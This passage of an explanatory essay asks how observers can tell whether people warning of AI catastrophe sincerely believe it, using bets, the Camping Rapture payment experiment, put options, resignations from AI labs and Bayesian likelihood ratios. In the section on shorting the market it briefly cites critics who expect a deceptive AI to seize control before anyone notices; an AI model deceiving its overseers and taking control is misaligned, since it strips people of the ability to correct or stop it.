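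His response to a slowdown by his rivals would therefore be more revealing. Someone who sincerely says "I'll slow down if they do" should then slow down, while someone who was using his rivals as an excuse will look for another excuse. The largest condition, an agreement between governments, hasn't been met. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

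Smaller conditions are easier to check. After Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies have given evaluators only some of the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. But the companies surely knew they had trade secrets when they made the promise.

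In a September 2026 statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on all the leading companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 30 November that it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every company should be willing to commit to the same. So nearly three months after the lawmakers' appeal, the companies had no shared standard that OpenAI could rely on. Competition law may be part of the reason, since Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A company that wanted an agreement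 could show that it had drafted one and asked for permission.

Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. His answer would show whether he keeps building because of the race or would choose to build even without it. If he answers before anyone offers such a pause, he will find it harder to change his reasons afterwards.

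## Bets, delayed payments and money given up

An observer can offer people small choices that sincere believers and pretenders should make differently, although nobody can offer Amodei a worldwide pause as a test. Bloom's professor may have set up his pension years ago, and his family may have views about it. Far fewer things would affect his answer if someone offered him a loan of $1,000 today, with $5,000 to be repaid in eleven years. By his own account there is a 99 per cent chance that he will never have to repay, so he should expect to repay $50 on average.

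### Why a bet on extinction reveals nothing

Willingness to bet on human extinction doesn't show how likely a person thinks it is. Suppose a bookmaker sells a £1 ticket that pays £1,000 if humanity is extinct by 2040. A woman who is 99 per cent sure of extinction won't buy one, because she couldn't collect the winnings, spend them or leave them to anyone. Her neighbour, who thinks the idea is ridiculous, won't buy one either. Selling the tickets is no better as a test, because both women should sell as many as they can, knowing they will never have to pay out.

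The difficulty is state-dependent utility, which means that money or goods are worth different amounts to a person in different outcomes. The economist Edi Karni has studied it since the 1980s. Illness is a familiar case, since £1,000 may be worth more than usual to a man who needs an operation, and less to one who is too ill to enjoy it. What someone will give for a ticket depends on

$$p \times u(x),$$

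where $p$ is her credence that the ticket will pay and $u(x)$ is what the prize $x$ would be worth to her if it did. An observer sees only the product. After extinction $u(x)$ is zero, so the product is zero whether $p$ is 1 per cent or 99.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990) that the problem can arise even with ordinary prizes. In a simplified version of their two-currency example, next year's exchange rate will be either 100 or 200 yen to the dollar. A trader is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 at the first rate and a ticket that pays $1 at the second. If an observer assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way, he will conclude that she thinks the rates equally likely. But she is also indifferent between 100 yen at the first rate and 200 yen at the second, since each buys a dollar. If he assumes instead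 that a yen is worth the same to her either way, he will conclude that she thinks the first rate twice as likely. Her choices are consistent with both conclusions, so the observer has to know which prize keeps its value, and no prize keeps its value after extinction.

Bets on related events can mislead for the same reason. Imagine a campaigner who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a treaty to restrain AI. She puts her chance of being alive in 2040 at 90 per cent with the treaty and 30 per cent without it. Suppose one ticket pays $100 in 2040 if there is a treaty, and another pays the same in 2040 if there isn't. Ignoring interest, the first is worth $18 to her and the second $24. Someone who compares the two prices will conclude that she thinks a treaty is 43 per cent likely, more than twice her real figure.

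The sum of the prices is more useful. Together the tickets pay her $100 in 2040 whatever governments do, and she will pay $42 for the pair because she thinks she has a 42 per cent chance of being alive to collect. An observer can therefore estimate how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is by asking how much money she would give up before it in exchange for money after it.

### Five dollars now or five hundred after the Rapture

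In May 2011, four economists had an unusually good opportunity to infer people's sincere beliefs from their choices about money. Harold Camping, the president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, had announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May. He said God would take the saved up to heaven, and everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world on 21 October. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than forty countries. According to the prophecy, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May.

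For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on the two Sundays before the date he had predicted for Judgement Day. For comparison, they recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ's return and a day of judgement, but they hold that nobody can know the date. On average, the Adventists in the study put the chance of Judgement Day coming in their lifetime at about 40 per cent.

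Everyone received $5 in cash for taking part, and chose between a further $5 by cheque that day and a larger cheque they could cash four weeks later. The form showed fifty balls, each marked with an amount from $1 to $500. Participants circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now, and the lowest amount circled was their cutoff. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. If the participant had circled the amount on the ball, they got a cheque for that amount dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, they got the $5 cheque.

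Participants had no reason to misstate their cutoff under this procedure. They couldn't get a bigger cheque by asking for more, because the ball set the amount. Someone who was willing to wait for $50 but circled only amounts above $100 risked getting $5 if the $50 ball came up.

The researchers also tried to remove the social pressures that make public sacrifices hard to interpret. Participants chose privately, and the researchers promised not to publish individual answers. They excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment and two people who turned out to be onlookers. That left 23 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists.

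The median Adventist was willing to wait four weeks for $7, and the average cutoff was about $20. Among Camping's followers, one person had a cutoff of $200. The other 22 preferred $5 that day to any amount on the form, including $500. If they had professed the prophecy only to fit in, their choices should have looked like the Adventists'.

For a follower who values each dollar equally and trusts the researchers to pay, turning down $500 makes sense only if

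$$5 > (1-p) \times 500,$$

so his credence in the prophecy must be above 99 per cent. People also dislike waiting, however. The median Adventist treated $7 in four weeks as equal to $5 now, and if Camping's followers were equally impatient, the threshold falls slightly, to 98.6 per cent. Distrust would lower it further. If a follower also thought there was only a one in ten chance that the later cheque would be good, he would still need a credence of about 86 per cent. Valuing each dollar equally is a cautious assumption here, since someone who has spent his savings because he expects the end will badly need $500 if it doesn't come.

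The calculation assumes that only money was at stake. Augenblick and colleagues think of faith as a choice, somewhat like Pascal's wager, in which a person adopts full belief in the hope of a heavenly reward and then acts as though the belief were certain. A follower with private doubts might have felt that circling $500 would be a lapse of faith that could lose him his salvation. If so, his refusal reflects both his desire to be a believer and what he expected to happen on 22 May, and his credence could be well below 99 per cent.

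To test whether people would choose differently when refusing to wait cost them more, the researchers gave some participants a 50 per cent chance that their choice would count and others a chance of only about 6 per cent. Someone willing to wait for anything above $5 would receive about $79 on average if his choice counted. Refusing every later amount therefore cost about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. Camping's followers refused the later payments in both groups. But with only 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and $37 is a small sum to give up for one's faith. The researchers wondered whether true believers would also have passed up $5,000 or $5 million, but ethics rules prevented them from offering such large sums, which might have been coercive.

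The choices matched the questionnaire, on which most followers said they were certain of the date. Their behavior after the date passed also suggests that they weren't pretending. Two hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the moderator of their online forum posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that Camping might have mistaken the time and that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that time passed too, somebody pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving. Followers who were pretending could have left the forum quietly, but the researchers had no posts to count from anyone who did.

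The journal version, *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016), describes the experiment as the first known to use payments to elicit religious beliefs. The experiment worked because the prophecy was extreme and its date was only days away. The method would work much less well for someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before a payment is due. He should ask for only 25 per cent more than he would if he felt safe, and differences in patience would hide that increase, since the median Adventist wanted 40 per cent more just for waiting four weeks. Bloom's professor, who puts the chance at 99 per cent, should ask for a hundred times as much, which ordinary impatience could not explain.

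### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet that also exchanges money now for money later (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, Caplan wins if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. Because the optimist pays first, the pessimist can enjoy the money even if he is right.

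Let $r$ be the annual return, above inflation, that Yudkowsky would want for postponing his spending if he were sure to survive, and $p$ his credence that AI will end the world before 2030. In 2017, the repayment was worth $200/(1+r)^{13}$ to him if he would have to make it, and he thought he would have to with probability $1-p$. He gains from the bet if that comes to less than $100, which means

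$$p > 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

In 2026 Caplan made a second bet on the same terms, paying Greg Colburn $250 in exchange for $500 in 2030. Caplan (2026) points out in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that this time he will double his money in under four years. The table shows how high each man's credence would have to be for him to gain. It treats the second bet as lasting exactly four years.

| Return wanted for waiting | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colburn, 4 years |
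|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |

Yudkowsky could accept the 2017 bet without thinking AI dangerous at all if he thought 5.5 per cent a fair rate for a loan. Caplan himself regards it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent. The bet doesn't reveal much about Caplan's beliefs either. He calls the worry about AI fanciful, but if he wants a 3 per cent return and expects Yudkowsky to pay, he should accept at any credence in catastrophe below 27 per cent.

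Colburn's acceptance is more informative, since if he had no fear of AI he would have to be willing to borrow at 19 per cent a year above inflation, and few people are. Some people do pay about that much on credit cards, though, and $250 is a small sum to spend to make a point. One reader of Caplan's post about the first bet made the same complaint, that Yudkowsky was using a trivial sum to signal his sincerity on a serious matter.

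Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part". He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his bets. So he asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, to exploit Caplan's luck and his own lack of it.

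The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the world ended either. He accepted that it made sense as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record. A homeowner who expected the world to end and only wanted money to spend before then could probably have borrowed far more than $100 against the house, at a lower rate than Caplan's.

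Caplan turns this into a criticism, saying he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. He thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. His criticism is fair to the professor but not to most people who worry about AI. Suppose someone borrows $10,000 for four years at a real rate of 5 per cent and puts the chance of catastrophe in that time at 20 per cent. He will owe $12,155 if he survives, so his expected repayment is $9,724, which is $276 less than he borrowed. For that expected gain, he takes an 80 per cent chance of owing $12,155 after the money has been spent. The engineer who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years faces only about a 10 per cent chance in the first four years, if the risk is spread evenly. She should therefore expect to lose money on this loan and should also turn down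 Colburn's bet.

One commenter said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky should accept this bet only if he puts the chance of that combination below 1 per cent. That would be a strong claim from someone who expects superintelligence to arrive. But superintelligence may take decades, which lowers the repayment's present value, and anyone who survived it might be so rich that $1,000 hardly mattered.

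A better version of Caplan's bet would use a list of repayments, as the Camping experiment did, to find the most the pessimist would agree to repay instead of getting a single yes or no. The sum would be large enough to matter to him, and the loan would be secured, because someone who expects the world to end may not save anything to repay it.

### Shorting the market

The economist Tyler Cowen has proposed a test that doesn't require finding an opponent willing to bet. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he asks people who expect an AI catastrophe whether they have considered shorting the market. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Cowen would also accept put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. A put whose fixed price is far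 below today's price is cheap and pays only after a large fall. The owner can lose no more than they paid for the put.

Cowen returned to the subject two years later in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), which suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keeping the rest of one's money in shares. Few if any of the worriers do this, so he suspects that deep down they sense it "really won't be that bad after all".

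His post quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a non-trivial risk that it kills everyone. Shorting would lose money in the first case, and the profits would be useless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that people worried about AI mostly give him advice to buy. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. He writes that, to an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

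This answers the charge of inconsistency, but owning Nvidia isn't evidence of fear, because an optimist would own it too. As the blog Strange Loop Canon puts it, nobody is betting on the "deadly" part of the belief.

Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of great worry before everyone dies, and that put options would pay off then. Some of his critics expect no such period, because a deceptive AI would take control before anyone noticed. In the Marginal Revolution post *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen observes that these critics are predicting that neither events nor their own arguments will persuade any more investors. He asks why they are so sure now if twenty more years of evidence won't persuade anyone else.

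It is fair to ask somebody who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and thinks it has a decent chance, why he isn't betting against AI companies. A ban would probably lower their share prices, and he would be alive to spend the winnings. But people could become much more worried about AI without the market falling, if the companies' profits were rising at the same time. A person can also be persuaded by an argument without expecting investors to act on it before it is too late.

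Timing is a more practical difficulty. Suppose a man spends $5,000 a year on put options for ten years, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a crash he could profit from in that time. To break even on average, he would need the crash to pay him about $500,000, or 100 times what he spent that year. If he thought the chance was 50 per cent, he would need about $100,000, or 20 times. The fall would also have to be deep and come before that year's options expired.

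Cowen calls the premiums an insurance policy, and people rightly buy insurance that loses money on average if it pays out when they need it most. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he argues that people should hold some puts if they expect calamities within ten years and the evidence is piling up, even if they don't know when trouble will come. When the podcaster Rob Wiblin raises the problem of which shares to short, Cowen replies that the risk can't be very systemic if that is so hard to tell. He adds that someone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly hasn't consumed any less. That is true if the buyer would never have spent the savings, but he could also have spent them on a holiday.

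In all of these calculations, the case for buying puts depends on their price and on the chance of a visible crash with time left afterwards, and hardly at all on the chance of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance but expects AI to cause a financial panic should buy them, while someone who gives it a 90 per cent chance and expects no warning should not. Strange Loop Canon at first agreed with Cowen, but later concluded that people who can't say what will happen, or when, have very little to bet on.

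Failing to buy put options is weak evidence of pretence, even for believers who expect a crash. Vanguard's clients hardly reduced their shareholdings when they thought a crash more likely, and nobody suspects them of pretending. Cowen's best argument is that the failure is odd in people who are so good at learning new subjects. He guesses that they express fear partly because it helps hold their group together. He may be right about some of them, but if they had never looked into puts for any other purpose either, the simpler explanation is that they dislike finance.

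A bet on interest rates might suit people who expect a catastrophe without warning. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected powerful AI soon, real interest rates should be high, because people would have less reason to save whether they thought AI would make them rich or kill them. Yet 30- to 50-year real rates were low. A believer could bet on those rates rising and collect before any catastrophe. But he would be betting that other people will come to share his belief and save less because of it, and sincere believers seem to change their saving very little. He could therefore lose money even if he is right about AI and others come to agree with him.

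### Giving something up

Someone has to offer a bet or a delayed payment, but a test sometimes arises in a person's own life, when acting on his stated beliefs means giving something up. Doing so is a costly signal if someone who holds the belief loses less by it than someone who only claims to hold it.

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people pay attention to these acts because anyone who learns from others risks being manipulated by a speaker who says one thing and believes another. He called them credibility-enhancing displays, meaning acts the speaker would be unlikely to perform unless he believed what he said. For example, a man who tells you a mushroom is safe would probably not eat it himself if he thought it might kill him. Henrich mainly wanted to explain how beliefs spread, including religious ones, so his theory is about which acts persuade an audience, and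 people can be persuaded by an act that had some other motive.

Most sacrifices separate believers from pretenders less well than the mushroom does. Suppose an employee gives up shares that he could sell for $1 million in ten years. A pretender gives up the full $1 million. A believer who sees a 20 per cent chance of dying before he can sell gives up an expected $800,000. His sacrifice shows that something mattered more to him than the money, but his belief in the risk accounts for only $200,000 of the $1 million, so we still need to find out what else motivated him.

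Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at about 70 per cent. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

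In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements, and there was an outcry. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then promised not to do so and released former employees from the agreements, so Kokotajlo didn't have to lose his shares. This doesn't weaken the evidence much, because he had good reason to think the money was gone when he refused to sign.

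If the shares were nearly all he had, other wealth can't explain his choice. He may have wanted publicity, and he did become well known and later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. But he couldn't have counted on an outcry when he refused, because few outsiders knew the terms existed. Moral discomfort is harder to rule out, because someone who thought the risk was only 1 per cent might also refuse to sell his right to criticise a former employer.

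A high credence in catastrophe does not clearly require refusing to sign, either. Someone who cared only about reducing the risk might have signed, kept the shares and given the money to safety research. By refusing, Kokotajlo showed that he valued being free to speak more than what the money could buy, for himself or for the cause. That fits someone who thinks he has an urgent warning to give, and it is hard to see why someone feigning that belief would give up so much money for the same freedom.

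Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares.

How much he gave up depends on what he would otherwise have done. If he would have stayed for years, he gave up years of shares, but he would have had to work for most of them. If he was going to leave soon anyway, he gave up only what he would have received by waiting until November. Companies often spread such grants evenly over four years, and on that schedule he would have received an eighth of his grant for the first six months. Even an eighth might be a large sum at a company like Anthropic, and someone who was only pretending to be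 alarmed could have collected it and left two months later.

His motives could still be mixed. By the time Mint reported on the resignation, more than 125 million people had viewed his post, and attention on that scale can lead to jobs, speaking invitations and influence. But he had little reason to expect so many views, since most resignation posts get far fewer. He could also afford to resign more easily than most people. He was 27, had spent three years training models at two leading AI companies, and still held equity in OpenAI. That equity gives him a financial interest in what investors think of AI, but he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to raise its share price.

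He seems unlikely to have held a grudge, since an employee who wanted revenge would probably have criticized Anthropic more harshly than he did. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

Moral discomfort is again the hardest motive to rule out. Coxon may simply have found the work unbearable, and a person can feel that way about a 5 per cent risk as well as a 50 per cent one. His OpenAI equity is a small clue. If he left mainly because he couldn't stand to profit from something dangerous, we would expect him to want to get rid of those shares too. He may have no easy way to sell them, so an observer would have to ask whether he has tried and what he would do with the money.

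Publicity is a problem with nearly all sacrifices of this kind. News outlets reported that some of Camping's followers were emptying their bank accounts and winding down their businesses, and several people in the experiment said they were making similar decisions. Their friends at the Bible study could admire these acts, whereas circling a box on a private form would earn them no admiration. A sacrifice that nobody hears about can't bring attention to the person who makes it. If an observer discovers one by accident, such as a large anonymous donation or a well-paid offer turned down without a word, it is therefore better evidence than a resignation that 125 million people have read about.

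## Weighing the observations together

A resignation that makes headlines is weaker evidence of sincerity than one that nobody hears about, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) states one version of the rule in terms of odds. Odds of 4 to 1 on sincerity mean that sincerity is four times as probable as insincerity, which is the same as a probability of 80 per cent. An observer starts with the odds he would give before looking at the person's conduct, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each thing he observes:

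$$\frac{P(\text{sincere} \mid E)}{P(\text{insincere} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{insincere})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{sincere})}{P(E \mid \text{insincere})}.$$

Here $E$ is the observation, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If sincere people are twice as likely as pretenders to do what she did, the odds double. If both are equally likely to do it, the odds don't change, however striking the act is.

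### A biologist who warns of a pandemic

A hypothetical biologist says that an engineered pandemic will probably kill most of humanity within twenty years. She has never attacked a laboratory. She pays into a pension much as her colleagues do. Last year she left a very well-paid job at a drug company to campaign for tighter controls. Before weighing these three facts, an observer who knows nothing else about her gives even odds that she believes her prediction. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

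| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violence | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary saving | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gave up large pay | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 4.2 |

The final odds that she is sincere are about 4.2 to 1, or 81 per cent. Her peacefulness makes almost no difference. Her pension counts only slightly against her sincerity, because most sincere believers also save normally. Nearly all the change in the odds comes from her giving up the job, although on these figures only one sincere believer in twenty would have done so.

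Suppose that her resignation made her famous, and that the prospect of fame triples a pretender's chance of resigning. The last ratio falls from 5 to 0.05/0.03, or 1.7, and the probability that she is sincere drops to 58 per cent. But a sincere campaigner also wants attention for her cause. If publicity doubles a sincere person's chance of resigning, to 0.10, the ratio is 3.3 and the probability is 74 per cent. An observer who takes the publicity into account therefore has to estimate how much it would tempt each kind of person.

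If she had kept her job, the ratio would have been 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, and the three observations together would have put the probability that she is sincere at 45 per cent. So resigning helps her case a great deal, and staying would hardly have hurt it. Political scientists who use process tracing, a method of testing rival explanations of a single case, call this kind of evidence a "smoking gun". It strongly supports an explanation when it turns up, but its absence proves little (BetterEvaluation, *Process Tracing*). Failing a "hoop test", by contrast, is very damaging to an explanation, and passing it helps only a little. For the biologist, a hoop test might be whether she can describe how the pandemic would start and spread, since nearly everyone who sincerely expects one could do that, and so could most pretenders.

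Evidence that shifts the odds slightly in either direction is called a "straw in the wind". Her pension is this kind of evidence, but critics often treat it as a "hoop test", which a sincere believer must pass. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) reworked a study of how unequal democracies tax their economic elites, replacing these named tests with probabilities. The names are handy, but a critic who uses probabilities has to say how many sincere believers he expects to fail.

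A critic can also confuse the probability that a pretender would behave a certain way with the probability that someone who behaves that way is pretending. In the table, 95 per cent of pretenders save normally, but that doesn't make someone who saves normally 95 per cent likely to be pretending. If pretence and sincerity were equally likely beforehand, the probability is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. In court, this mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, because a prosecutor might argue that a match which is rare among innocent people shows that the defendant is unlikely to be innocent. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, discusses how forensic examiners can use likelihood ratios to avoid it.

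The starting odds matter too. An observer who thinks that nine in ten people who make such predictions are pretending starts at odds of 1 to 9, and the same three observations bring him only to a 32 per cent probability that the biologist is sincere. Two people can therefore agree on every ratio in the table and still disagree about her. If so, they should argue about how common pretence is, which they can't settle by looking at her pension.

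### What each explanation predicts

The calculation so far includes only two possibilities, but a sincere person's temperament, principles or strategy can also cause a gap between their words and deeds. The next table compares what the four explanations predict.

| Observation | Insincerity | Temperament | Principle | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private against public words | Less worried in private | Much the same in both | Much the same in both | Vary with the listener, and often more worried in private |
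| Conduct in unrelated dangers | Acts on the dangers he does believe in | Neglects or courts those too | Keeps the same rule in other causes | Looks for what works there too |
| Response to a changed incentive | Warnings fade when they stop paying | Little change | Little change | Conduct changes, with or without news about the danger |
| Response to an easy or permitted way to act | Ignores it unless somebody is watching | Takes it | Takes it if his rule allows it | Takes it unless it would spoil the plan |
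| Support for a binding limit that costs him something | Opposes it or tries to weaken it | Agrees with it but does little for it | Supports it unless the limit itself breaks his rule | Supports it if it binds his rivals too |
| Statements made before there was anything to gain | Few or none | The same warnings | The same warnings, and the rule | The same warnings, sometimes with the plan |

No single row separates all four. Temperament and principle look the same in private conversation, for instance, so an observer has to look at unrelated dangers to tell them apart. The observer also has to note whether the person sounds more or less frightened in private than in public, because it would be a mistake to hold greater private fear against them.

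### A company head who builds what he calls dangerous

The same method works with four explanations. *Bayes' rule, odds form* has an example with three murder suspects. Before anyone finds the weapon, the probabilities that Reverend Green, Mrs White and Colonel Mustard did it are in the ratio 20 to 2 to 1. The weapon turns out to be a wrench, which they would have used with probabilities of 60, 90 and 30 per cent respectively. Multiplying each suspect's two numbers gives a new ratio of 40 to 6 to 1. Mrs White was the most likely to use a wrench, but Green is still by far the most likely murderer because he was ten times as likely as she was before the weapon was found.

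A man who runs an AI company might say that what it is building has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. He may think the real chance is negligible and say 20 because it gets him attention. He may believe the figure but feel nothing, or enjoy the danger. He may believe it and think it would be wrong to hold back a technology that could cure people who are dying now. Or he may believe it and think that less careful rivals will build the same thing if he stops.

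Each explanation starts with a probability of 25 per cent. An observer then learns six things about the man. Each number in the table is the probability that a man who fits the explanation would do what this man did. The numbers are again illustrative.

| What he did | Insincerity | Temperament | Principle | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same figure in leaked private messages | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
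| Takes ordinary care of his health and money | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Delayed his next model after his main rival did | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Turned down a free, confidential safety inspection | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Campaigned for a law that would cost his company a third of its revenue | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Wrote about the danger years before he founded the company | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
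| **Probability after all six** | **1%** | **5%** | **2%** | **92%** |

The law affects the result most. Without it, strategy would be at 71 per cent and insincerity at 6. He would have little reason to give up a third of his revenue to prevent a danger he thought negligible, but good reason to want his rivals bound by the same rule if he feared them. His care for his own health lowers temperament from 18 per cent to 5, but it does not separate insincerity from strategy, since both columns contain 0.80.

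Of the six observations, only his refusal of the inspection favours insincerity over strategy, by 2 to 1. A critic who knew nothing else would be right to become more suspicious of him. He may have been guarding trade secrets, which is why the table lists a 30 per cent chance that a strategist would refuse.

The details of the law also matter. If the law would cost his smaller competitors even more and leave him with the market, a pretender might campaign for it as readily as a strategist would. Raising the probability that a pretender would campaign for it from 0.04 to 0.40 raises the probability that the man is insincere from 1 per cent to 7 per cent. If everyone knew that the law had no chance of passing, he risked nothing by supporting it, and the observer should discount his support in the same way. The observer needs to read the draft and find out how likely it was to pass when the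 man came out for it.

Equal starting probabilities may be too generous to a man with billions at stake, but starting insincerity at 70 per cent and the other three at 10 each still leaves it at only 5 per cent after the same six observations. Errors in the ratios would matter much more. With equal starting probabilities, strategy ends up 120 times as probable as insincerity, but that figure is the product of six guesses. If each guess favours strategy 1.5 times as much as it should, the true figure is about 10. The 92 per cent is therefore much less reliable than it looks, although the ranking would stay the same.

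Each of these numbers depends on an assumption about how well people act on their beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the observer has to supply that assumption. An observer who assumes that frightened people always act on their fear will choose different numbers from one who has read that Vanguard's clients did not always do so.

### Mixed motives

The calculation treats the four explanations as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. But a person can have several motives at once, and the company head may fear his rivals and also love competing with them. A 92 per cent probability for the strategy explanation therefore doesn't mean that strategy makes up 92 per cent of his motivation.

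The remedy is to list the mixture as a separate explanation. Suppose a man with both motives would do the six things with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and that all five explanations start out equally likely. Strategy alone then ends up with a probability of 67 per cent and the mixture with 27, while insincerity stays at about 1. Adding the mixture changes the observer's view of why the man builds but hardly affects the judgement that he believes in the danger. His motive may matter more than his sincerity to a voter deciding how far to trust him with a lead over his rivals.

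A mixture of strategy and exaggeration is harder to rule out. Suppose he thinks the risk is 10 per cent and says 20. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is ample reason to want the law, to delay when his rival does, and to have written about the subject years ago. Such acts are much better evidence that somebody takes a danger seriously than of the probability he assigns to it. Only the private messages would reveal the exaggeration. If an exaggerator has a 0.2 chance of repeating the public figure in private, and is otherwise just like the honest strategist, the honest strategist is only three times as probable. That leaves a one in four chance, between those two, that he doubled the number.

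### How people infer beliefs from acts

People do something like multiplying likelihood ratios without noticing, though hardly anyone does it deliberately when a stranger says the world is ending. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to his campus, which has two parking spots for them. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

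People who watched the animation judged that the character wanted Mexican food most and had expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot, though that truck never appears. They inferred the desire and the false belief together, since neither alone explains the detour.

The researchers compared such judgements with a model that assumes the student acts roughly sensibly, dislikes walking, and updates his beliefs when he sees something new. The model applies Bayes' rule to every combination of belief and desire that might explain his path. Across 73 scenarios, its answers correlated at 0.91 with 16 participants' average judgement of his desires, and at 0.78 with their judgements of his beliefs.

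Two simplified versions of the model did much worse. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and the other that walking took him no effort. Both still predicted judgements about desires fairly well, but their correlations with judgements about beliefs were close to zero. Participants apparently used the fact that he had gone out of his way to infer what he expected, which is also why people find a sacrifice more persuasive than a speech. A much cruder rule, based only on which way he was heading, matched the belief judgements about as well as the full model, but its correlation with the desire judgements was much lower, at 0.62.

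Judgements about beliefs also varied more than judgements about desires, and depended more on small changes in the layout. This is a problem for anyone inferring a stranger's beliefs from her pension, where the equivalent of the layout would include whether her employer enrolled her automatically and whether her husband manages the money. The study compared people with a model, so it shows that people reason in this way but doesn't show whether they are right about real people, who, unlike the animated student, may have a spouse, a reputation or a reason to mislead others.

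*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends this work and sets out the calculation explicitly. Its program lists every combination of a goal and a starting situation and gives each a weight. As each act occurs, the program multiplies that weight by the act's probability under that combination. The company head's table does the same with four motives. The program can use such a short list because it assumes that the person being watched knows his surroundings perfectly, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about an extinction risk.

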